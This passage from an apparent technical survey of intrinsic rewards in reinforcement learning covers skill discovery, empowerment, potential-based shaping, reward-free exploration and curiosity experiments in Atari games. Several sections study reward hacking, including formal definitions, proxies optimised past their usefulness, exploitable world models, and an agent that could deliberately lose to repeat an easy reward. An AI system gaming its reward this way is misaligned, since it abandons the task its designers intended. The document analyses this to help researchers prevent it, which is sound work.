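Competence rewards depend on how reliably the agent's choices lead to different results. In skill discovery, the agent draws a random label u at the start of an episode, and the policy receives u along with the latent state. A classifier q then tries to identify the label from the states that the agent visits. DIAYN, the best-known method of this kind, uses the reward:

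r = log q(u | s) − log p(u)

Here p(u) is the probability of drawing the label. With 50 equally likely labels, a classifier that cannot distinguish them assigns each a probability of 1/50, and the reward is 0. If the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reward is ln 25, or about 3.2. If it is certain and correct, the reward is at its maximum, ln 50, or about 3.9. The agent has to behave recognisably differently for each label to earn a high reward.

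The formula comes from the mutual information between states and labels, I(s; u) = H(u) − H(u | s). The distribution from which labels are drawn fixes H(u), so only H(u | s) can change, and the average of log q(u | s) is a lower bound on −H(u | s). Liu and Abbeel object that this objective does not require exploration. An agent can make 50 labels perfectly distinguishable by stopping at a different spot near its starting point for each one, and it then gains no more reward by going further.

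A method called DADS starts from the same mutual information, written as H(s) − H(s | u). It rewards transitions that are easy to predict from the agent's own label and hard to predict from other labels. According to Liu and Abbeel, such methods still give larger rewards for known states than for new ones. An agent predicts better in places it has already visited, so rewarding predictability discourages exploration.

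Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey about the states that follow:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(a; s′ | s)

Here s′ is a later state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a grid where the agent can reliably move in four directions, the middle of a room has four distinct outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes and 1.58 bits. At the bottom of a pit that the agent can't leave, the empowerment is zero. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore favors states from which it can reach many others. The reward doesn't depend on novelty, and noise that the actions can't influence doesn't increase it.

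Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, so most of the empowerment rewards in Keller and colleagues' comparison are rough substitutes. One is the log-probability of the next features given the current features and the action, minus their log-probability given the current features alone. It covers a single step and omits the maximum, so it does not measure the long-term freedom of action that makes empowerment appealing.

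### Keeping the reward from changing the world model

All 24 rewards in Keller and colleagues' comparison connect to the world model in the same way:

φₜ = f(sg(hₜ))

rₜ = g(φₜ, aₜ, φₜ₊₁; mₜ)

Each method defines its own f, which may transform h into other features, and its own g, which computes the reward. The symbol m stands for anything else the method needs, such as an episodic memory or the current skill label. The stop-gradient operation sg passes h forward unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back, so training these networks does not change the world model.

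Without the gradient block, each reward would alter the latent states differently. A next-state predictor could lower its loss by removing detail from the latent states, and a skill classifier could lower its loss by adding information about which skill the policy is carrying out. A comparison of two rewards would then mix the effect of the data each one collects with the effect of its gradients, whereas the block leaves only the effect of the data.

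Keller and colleagues also treat the reward as a fixed number when they train the policy, so the policy has to learn which actions increase it by trying different ones in imagination and comparing the returns. Plan2Explore instead passes gradients through the disagreement formula to its policy, and these indicate how each action should change to increase the reward. Treating the reward as fixed lets Keller and colleagues use the same training method for all their rewards, including those without useful gradients.

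ICM originally learned its features from images, so it could extract any information that helped it identify the agent's actions. When gradients are blocked at the latent state, ICM can use only the information the world model has already kept. If the world model has dropped a small object from h, no intrinsic reward computed from h can direct the agent towards that object, and the reward's gradient cannot reach the world model to restore it.

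## What has been proved about adding or replacing rewards

Even a small intrinsic reward can change which behaviour is best for the agent. Suppose an agent can either finish its task in one step, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives a bonus b per step. Waiting forever returns b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ is 0.99. If b exceeds 0.01, an agent that maximises its return never finishes. Waiting for a while and then finishing returns less than waiting forever, because each further step of delay adds b and reduces the value of the final reward by 1%.

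Novelty bonuses shrink with familiarity, so they delay the agent rather than stop it permanently. If the bonus on the n-th visit is 0.1/√n, the agent gains by loitering until about the hundredth visit. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, each step of delay reduces the value of the final point by only 0.3%, so the same bonus keeps the agent loitering for about 1,100 visits. If the visit count restarts with every episode, the delay recurs in every episode, however long the agent trains.

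### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus never causes this problem. It uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along any path:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

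The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and the task continues indefinitely, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If episodes end, setting the potential of every final state to zero removes it. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the same.

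In the loitering example, let the potential be −5 where the agent loiters and 0 once it has finished. Each step of loitering then gives a reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05, five times the amount that stopped the agent from finishing before. But finishing now gives a bonus of 5 on top of the 1 point for the task. Loitering forever returns 100 × 0.05 = 5 and finishing returns 6, so finishing is still better by 1 point.

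A novelty bonus rewards the agent for being in unfamiliar states, but nothing offsets the bonuses the agent gives up when the episode ends. The bonus also depends on visit counts or on how a network has been trained so far, whereas a potential depends only on the current state.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions of this theorem and of later extensions. The 1999 paper also proved a converse, that no other bonus computed from single transitions is safe in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma points out that other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular environment.

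The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a potential computed from a Dreamer agent's latent states changes whenever the world model trains. A 2012 extension allows the potential to change if each bonus uses the potential of s from when the agent left s and the potential of s′ from when it reached s′. A replay buffer can break this pairing if the agent updates only one of the two stored values. Recomputing both with the current potential is valid at that moment, but the agent then trains on a series of slightly different problems.

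Training in imagination adds a difficulty because an imagined sequence stops after 15 steps, which leaves the term γ¹⁵Φ(s₁₅). The critic has to cancel this term by learning values that are lower by Φ. Until it does, nearly the whole error enters the policy's training, because with γ = 0.997, γ¹⁵ is still 0.96. Deep reinforcement learning also departs from the theory in simpler cases. Adding a constant to a potential should not affect which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which it measurably changed how well agents learned.

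### Repaying novelty bonuses: PBIM and GRM

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert most novelty bonuses into the safe form. Their method is called potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. The agent receives its usual bonus F at every step but the last. At the last step of an episode of N steps, it repays all of them:

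repayment = (F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_N₋₂) / γᴺ⁻¹

Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ makes up for the discounting of the last step, so the bonuses and the amount subtracted at that step add up to zero over the episode. At any point in the episode, the bonuses the agent has yet to collect will cancel, because they will be subtracted at the end. The bonuses it has already collected will be subtracted too, but its next action cannot change that amount. The next action can therefore change the return only through the task reward.

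The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later in the episode. RND and ICM meet this condition, but empowerment generally doesn't, because it measures what the agent could do next.

A bonus that always adds up to zero would be useless to an agent with perfect foresight, but it helps a learning agent because the deductions that cancel the early bonuses come late. The agent follows the bonuses for some time before its value estimates take these deductions into account, and in that time it may find the task's reward.

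In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalised PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus at any later step, as long as it does so exactly once. With a delay of D steps, the reward in the middle of an episode is Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ. PBIM is the case that cancels every bonus at the end of the episode. They also tried normalised versions, which first subtract the running average from each bonus so that the agent does not learn to associate the end of an episode with a large loss.

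They tested both methods in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to the same position during the episode. The table shows results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. With these values, a detour to a new tile earns up to 0.025, while the delay lowers the discounted goal reward by only 0.005.

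| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | never converged | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus added | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never converged | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

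The agent needed some bonus to learn the task, but with the plain bonus it also learned to wander, and GRM removed most of the wandering. The proof covers every converted version in the table, including the PBIM agent that never learned to reach the goal. It guarantees that the conversion doesn't change which policy is best, but not that training will find that policy. When α was 0.005 and γ was 0.99, the bonus for a new tile was smaller than the value lost by reaching the goal later, and the agent with the plain bonus needed 37.3 steps, close to the 35.9 of an agent with no bonus. The reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs, so the small differences in the table mean little.

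Forbes and colleagues also tested a small cliff-walking grid where no bonus is needed. An agent without one found the best route in about 500 episodes, while an agent with an RND bonus took about 4,000 to reach similar scores. Agents using the normalised conversions learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus. However, the researchers had multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and slowed the RND predictor's learning so that the bonus would not fade, which made it unusually distracting.

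Both methods did badly in a harder game. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) added them to an RND agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. With PBIM, the agent never scored a point, although they ran each version only once. PBIM failed because it divides by γᴺ⁻¹, which makes the repayment very large in long episodes. With a bonus of 0.01 per step and γ at 0.99, the repayment is about 1.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. GRM worked best with D = 1, but over ten runs it still scored significantly lower than the plain RND bonus. A third method steadily reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. It did well at first, but did worse as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

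ADOPS changes a bonus only when the bonus would affect the choice of action. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy's average, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action unattractive. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat plain RND over 20 runs (p = 0.038). The guarantee behind ADOPS depends on accurate value estimates, but a neural network's estimates are only approximate.

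None of these agents had a world model, and PBIM would fit badly with one. To cancel its bonuses, PBIM subtracts an amount that depends on every bonus since the start of the episode, and nothing requires a latent state to record them. The subtraction also happens at the end of the episode, which most 15-step imagined sequences don't reach. GRM with a short delay would fit better, since it would cancel most bonuses within the same imagined sequence.

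### The Bayes-adaptive account

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object in *BAMDP Shaping* that PBIM takes back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, even though what the agent learned is still useful in the next one. They propose a framework that treats the agent's knowledge as part of its state. Each state is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's physical situation and h is its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent starts with probabilities for the environments it might be in and updates them with each observation. A learning algorithm is then a policy, because it maps each pair (s, h) to an action, and the best one explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

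The value V(s, h) is the return that this best algorithm expects from the pair. It splits into two parts, with h₀ as the history at the very start:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of information, the extra return the algorithm expects because of what it has observed. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because it narrows down where the reward can be. Watching random images on a television lengthens the history but has no value of information, because the images don't help the agent earn more reward. Lidayan and colleagues use this to explain why curiosity works in environments where prediction error or novelty rises and falls with the value of information, and fails in others.

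The value of information also shows that exploring more isn't always better. In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a plant that is usually the best food nearby, but in 10% of cases a neighbouring bush is better. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, the best learning algorithm stays on the plant and never finds out whether the bush is better. A bonus that made it check the bush every time would lower its expected return.

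In this framework, the potential φ depends on the history, and the bonus is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about such bonuses. One concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. In that setting, bonuses of this form never change which learning algorithm is best, and no other form guarantees this.

In one test, an algorithm had ten pulls to divide between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Rewarding it for pulling whichever machine paid out first made it stay too long with the worse machine when that one got lucky early. Using the number of those pulls as a potential instead made the algorithm learn faster, and it still reached the best strategy.

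The result for ordinary reinforcement learning requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training, such as the number of distinct places visited. The bonuses in an episode again cancel, so their sum depends on the policy only through the potential at the end of the episode. Because the potential is bounded, after some point in training it can rise by at most some small ε. From then on, the policy with the highest total return is at most ε worse at the task than the best policy. The theorem doesn't give the time needed to reach this point.

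Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows the difference between the types of bonus. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses a point for every step until it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses over ten runs each:

- A bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley led to policies that avoided the flag to keep collecting the bonus.
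- With the same distance as an ordinary potential, the agent didn't avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than without a bonus.
- With a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner.

Prediction error and disagreement do not meet the condition, because both can go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing the part of a curiosity reward that encourages better predictions with the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. A noisy television can't keep raising this best accuracy. In a Dreamer agent, accuracy would have to be measured on images rather than latent states, because latent states change their meaning as the encoder trains.

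Bahrpeyma compares all these results and finds that they give guarantees about the decision problem but leave open questions about neural networks, replayed data and learned value estimates. The results also apply only to bonuses added to a task reward. If a computed reward replaces the task reward, the training objective no longer contains a task whose best policy could be preserved.

### Exploring before the task is known

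An agent that explores without a task needs a different guarantee, namely that its data will be good enough for whatever task it receives later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved one for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives reward functions, each paying between 0 and 1 per step, and has to compute a policy for each from its stored data alone. With probability at least 1 − p, every policy comes within ε of the best possible return if the number of exploration episodes is at least:

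c × (H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε)

Here c is a constant and ι is log(SAH/(pε)). The guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the data. This is the theoretical counterpart of the zero-shot evaluation in Plan2Explore. The algorithm works in four stages:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, pay a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learn policies that get there as often as possible.
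2. Collect data by running these policies in random order.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
4. For each reward function, plan with the estimated probabilities.

The proof ignores any state that no policy can reach with probability above a small threshold, since rewards there hardly affect the return. For all other states, the data contain enough visits to estimate what each action does.

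Exploring without knowing the reward takes more episodes. With a known reward, the number of episodes needed grows as SAH²/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that without one, it must grow at least as S²AH²/ε², which is S times more. For 100 states (S), 4 actions (A), 20 steps per episode (H) and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 16 million and 1.6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Later algorithms reduced the dependence on episode length. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one of them reduced the number of episodes by a factor of H by using an exploration bonus of 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

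The proof requires a finite list of states, and there are far too many latent states for such a list. In DreamerV2, the random part of the latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations before counting the deterministic part. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the list of states with a list of d features and trains the agent on an exploration reward alone. But it assumes the features are known in advance and transitions are exactly linear in them. A world model learns its features from data the agent is still collecting, and its transitions are not linear.

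These theorems therefore don't guarantee that a Dreamer agent will explore enough. They do establish that data collected without a task can, in principle, serve every task, and that the difficulty lies in covering the environment. They also suggest a weakness of curiosity rewards. Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns to reach every reachable state, whereas a disagreement reward leads the agent only to states where the predictions of a few small networks still differ.

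### What skill discovery can supply

Skill-discovery methods such as DIAYN learn a set of behaviours that can be reused for a later task. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses these methods by representing each policy as the share of time it spends in each state. The shares achievable in an environment form a convex shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner represents an optimal policy.

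Maximising the mutual information between skills and states selects skills at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, as far as possible from the average of all the skills. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some reward. But no more distinct skills than there are states are needed to maximise the objective, and the set can have many more corners. With three states, for example, the set can be a hexagon, but three skills are enough to maximise the objective. If a task's best policy is at one of the other corners, none of the skills matches it.

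The paper also proves that the average state distribution of the learned skills is the best possible starting point for adapting to a new reward when an opponent picks the reward that is hardest to adapt to. Difficulty here is the return lost while adapting plus how far the agent has to move from its starting distribution over states. This result supports using skill discovery to prepare for further learning, but not relying on the learned skills to already include the best policy for a new reward.

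The analysis assumes that the method finds the true maximum and can measure mutual information exactly, but DIAYN's classifier gives only a lower bound on mutual information. When the classifier takes latent states as input, skills can also differ in ways that appear in those states but are irrelevant to any task.

### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite order:

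J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot simply decides for each room whether to clean it.

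This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half of the time and cleans nothing else scores 0.5 on both the second proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The main theorem generalises this. It applies when the available policies include all small variations around some policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour usually raises one and lowers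 the other.

Potential-based bonuses pass this test because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A novelty reward used alone fails it unless it ranks policies in the same order as the task reward.

Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies makes useful unhackable proxies possible, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the earlier result.

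Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if any bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a more lenient definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it defines hacking as the case where the best policy for the proxy does worse at the true task than the reference policy.

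Under either definition, which policy gets tested matters most for an explore-first agent. An exploration policy can score very badly at the task and still collect the data that a separate task policy needs. This is why Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't conflict with Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Augmentation trains one policy on both rewards, so any conflict between them affects the behaviour being scored.

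The theorem assumes finitely many states and fixed reward functions, but an intrinsic reward changes throughout training. A policy that acts on latent states acts the same way in all situations that share a latent state, so the available policies may not include all the small variations the theorem requires. If they don't, the theorem doesn't prove that hacking is possible, but the smaller set of policies can still contain a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite order.

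### Optimising a proxy too far

Reward hacking often begins only after training has raised the true score for a while. Suppose a robot has six minutes to clean two rooms. Cleaning room A takes two minutes and cleaning room B takes one. Either room can be cleaned repeatedly, and each cleaning adds 1 point to the true score, but the proxy counts only cleanings of A. At first, the robot cleans B twice and idles for the other four minutes, for a true score of 2. As training raises the proxy, the robot first uses its idle time to clean A twice, which raises the true score to 4. It can then raise the proxy further only by replacing the two cleanings of B with a third cleaning of A, which lowers the true score to 3.

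*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains such reversals geometrically. Each policy is a point given by its visit counts, and the achievable points again form a shape with flat sides. While the policy moves through the interior, it can follow the proxy reward directly, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true return.

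They derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy. The rule stops training as soon as the direction of travel is more than 90 degrees from some reward within that angle. In the cleaning example, the two rewards are 45 degrees apart. Giving up B for A means moving at about 63 degrees to the proxy, and the two angles add up to more than 90, so the rule stops training at the true score of 4. The rule can also stop training that would have kept improving the true score.

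The rule needs exact visit counts and a known limit on the angle. A designer who trains a neural network on latent states has neither, and the angle between a curiosity reward and a future task is unknown by definition. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy stays fixed, but a curiosity reward changes direction as the agent learns.

Errors in a world model can cause the same kind of reversal even if the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two transition models as exploitable if, under the same reward, policy π has a higher expected return than π′ in one model and a lower one in the other. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It also shows that restricting the set to finitely many policies, which makes unhackable proxies possible, gives no similar guarantee for world models. Every exploitable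 pair of models has a corresponding hackable pair of rewards, but the reverse is not true. For example, if the rewards and policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can still do harm but a wrong world model can't.

As a partial remedy, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot exceed that tolerance. Dreamer's 15-step sequences don't by themselves provide such a horizon, because the critic extends the policy's objective to hundreds of steps.

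### Exploration that cannot be undone

Most of these results assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Jin and colleagues' agent starts over in every episode, as do agents in most simulated tasks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment.

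Such an agent can never permanently rule out an action it hasn't tested enough. In some environment consistent with everything it has seen so far, that action leads to a much higher reward, so the agent has to keep trying it to be sure of doing well there too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if the action is fatal in the agent's actual environment, then with probability 1 the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to take the action. Their proof assumes that the actual environment never offers nearly the maximum conceivable reward, because an agent already receiving that much would have no reason to explore further.

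Slowing down exploration doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an agent takes a fatal action with probability 1/n at its n-th opportunity, starting from n = 2. Its chance of surviving through the N-th opportunity is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which equals 1/N and approaches zero as N grows. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the agent has a ½ chance of surviving forever, because it has a ½ chance of never trying the action. But if the action were rewarding instead of fatal, the agent would miss the reward with the same probability. The paper's alternative is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to match the mentor's performance.

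The theorem doesn't apply directly to Dreamer agents, because no neural network is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment. Its conclusion is therefore uncertain for them, but this doesn't show that they are safe. Their policies can first try a dangerous action in imagination without harm, but this helps only if the world model predicts the danger. An agent rewarded for disagreement among its predictors receives the most reward where they have too little data to agree on what will happen, including whether the agent will survive.

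## Game experiments with curiosity alone and with curiosity added

Much of the evidence on intrinsic rewards comes from agents that learn only from actual play, without practising on sequences imagined by a world model. If they have a network that predicts the next observation, they use it only to compute the reward. Their policies can't exploit errors in imagined sequences, so it is easier to see what the reward itself does. The best-known experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and later work has changed how researchers interpret them.

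### Playing without a score

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents learned from images with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps from the agent's most recent experience. The researchers used the game score only to measure how well the agents played.

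An agent that never sees the game's score can still learn something about the task from when episodes end. Reinforcement learning programs usually tell the agent when an episode ends, and the return excludes any reward after that point. In many games the episode ends when the player loses. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step whatever it does, with γ at 0.99. Surviving forever gives a return of 100, while losing after 50 steps gives about 39.5, so the agent learns to survive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, surviving is enough to get a high score. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent would learn to lose as fast as possible. A squared prediction error is never negative, so using it as a reward would encourage survival even if the error had nothing to do with novelty.

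Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. Losing became an ordinary step from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next, and the return continued across it. The agents still learned to avoid losing, because a new game starts in a place they had seen many times and could predict well. This incentive comes from curiosity but also depends on the game, since a curious agent could gain by losing if each new game started somewhere unfamiliar.

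Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. They were ahead for most of training in 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. The curious agents also succeeded in Breakout, where each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern and losing restores the familiar wall. Both effects give the agent a reason to keep hitting bricks.

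In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in such games depends little on exploration, or that the curious agents explored them inefficiently.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained with 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128 reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Another experiment tested whether curiosity learned on one level helped on another. After training on level 1-1, agents with random features and agents with inverse-dynamics features both had a head start on level 1-2, which looks similar. On level 1-3, which has night-time colours, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features had one. This suggests that learned features transfer better than random ones, but the experiment covered only two pairs of levels.

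### Do games reward novelty by design?

Burda and colleagues attribute these successes to game designers, who arrange their games to lead players from one new experience to the next. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the unfamiliar scenery and the end of the level lie in the same direction. If this is right, curiosity should work in games where new experiences raise the score and fail in others. Atlantis and Ice Hockey fit the pattern, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, so these games don't test it independently.

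*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test, using Crafter, a survival game with Minecraft-like crafting and a tree of achievements. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without being told the goal or shown a score. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps on either an entropy reward, a novelty reward, or a task reward based on the game's achievements. They compared the players and agents on five measures, such as the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited.

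The adults beat both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agents on all five measures, and the agents with the task reward beat the intrinsically rewarded agents on most. Human design alone therefore did not make these intrinsic rewards as useful as the game's own reward, at least within a million steps.

The human players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy (they reached more varied states) and higher empowerment (they found more ways to affect the game). Their information gain, which the researchers measured by how rarely the player had tried each action in each state, did not correlate with achievements. A player can raise it by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Part of the correlation with entropy and empowerment may come from the definition of a state, which includes the player's inventory. Collecting a material or making a tool changes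 the inventory and also counts as an achievement.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) provides evidence for the design explanation. Its agents play Game Boy games and receive a higher reward the less a screen resembles the most similar screen in memory. After each round of training, the best runs fill the memory for the next round, so later agents have to find something else. The agents regularly discovered game-specific mechanics, including some that a separate agent controlled by a vision-language model did not know or could not use reliably. The examples come from trajectories that the researchers selected as interesting, so they show that curiosity can lead to such discoveries, but not how often.

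The same alignment is not guaranteed outside games. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a simple environment where policies that maximise common count-based, prediction-error and empowerment rewards learn strictly less than another available policy.

### Montezuma's Revenge without points

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of keys, locked doors and traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player needs hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on it without using the game's score as a reward. As in the study of 54 environments, the agents explored more when their return included rewards from after a game over. One run found 21 rooms.

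In this setting, with an intrinsic discount factor of 0.999, four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points. That is more than the average human score of 4,753, although the comparison is between an agent's best game and a human average. The agents earned points as a by-product of seeking new rooms, because opening a door requires a key and picking up the key earns points.

The agents did not keep scoring at this level. Once picking up a key and opening a door had become familiar, these actions earned little intrinsic reward, so the policy stopped following the successful route even though the agent's experience still included it. A single policy trained on a fading reward can therefore discover how to do a task and then stop doing it.

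### Adding a bonus to the task reward

One way to prevent this is to keep the task reward and add the intrinsic one as a bonus. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. (In a later version of the maze, the researchers added a television, which slowed these agents down considerably.)

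The same study added a small bonus, with a weight of 0.01, in five Atari games with sparse rewards. The bonus raised the average score in four of them, but the evidence is weak because each game had only three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as happens when only one of three runs scores. In Private Eye, the average fell from 5,020 to 3,037.

For RND, Burda and colleagues had to combine an intrinsic return that continues after a game over with a task return that stops there. If the intrinsic return also stopped, the agent would become too cautious, because attempting a difficult jump towards an unexplored room would risk all its future novelty rewards. If the task return continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat.

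Their solution was to train two value estimates, one for each reward, and add them:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates the task return up to the end of the episode, and V_I estimates the intrinsic return across episodes. The two can be estimated separately because the total return is their sum. Each estimate can also have its own discount factor. Raising the task's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. A reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its size at 0.99 and 74% at 0.999. Raising the intrinsic discount factor as well made the results worse.

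Letting the intrinsic return continue across episodes increased the number of rooms found but hardly changed the average score. When both returns stopped at a game over, two value estimates were no better than one. Two estimates were useful because they allowed different time spans for the two rewards.

The table shows average final scores in six games with sparse rewards. Both agents used the higher discount factor for the task reward.

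| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. In Pitfall!, neither agent found a positive reward. Training took 1.97 billion frames per game, or more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

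In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the first level. The level has six doors and four single-use keys. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors closed and giving up the points for opening them. RND's bonus for saving keys was too small to offset the lost points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that give up something now for a discovery much later. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping over skulls and other dangers.

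### The benchmark on a stronger agent

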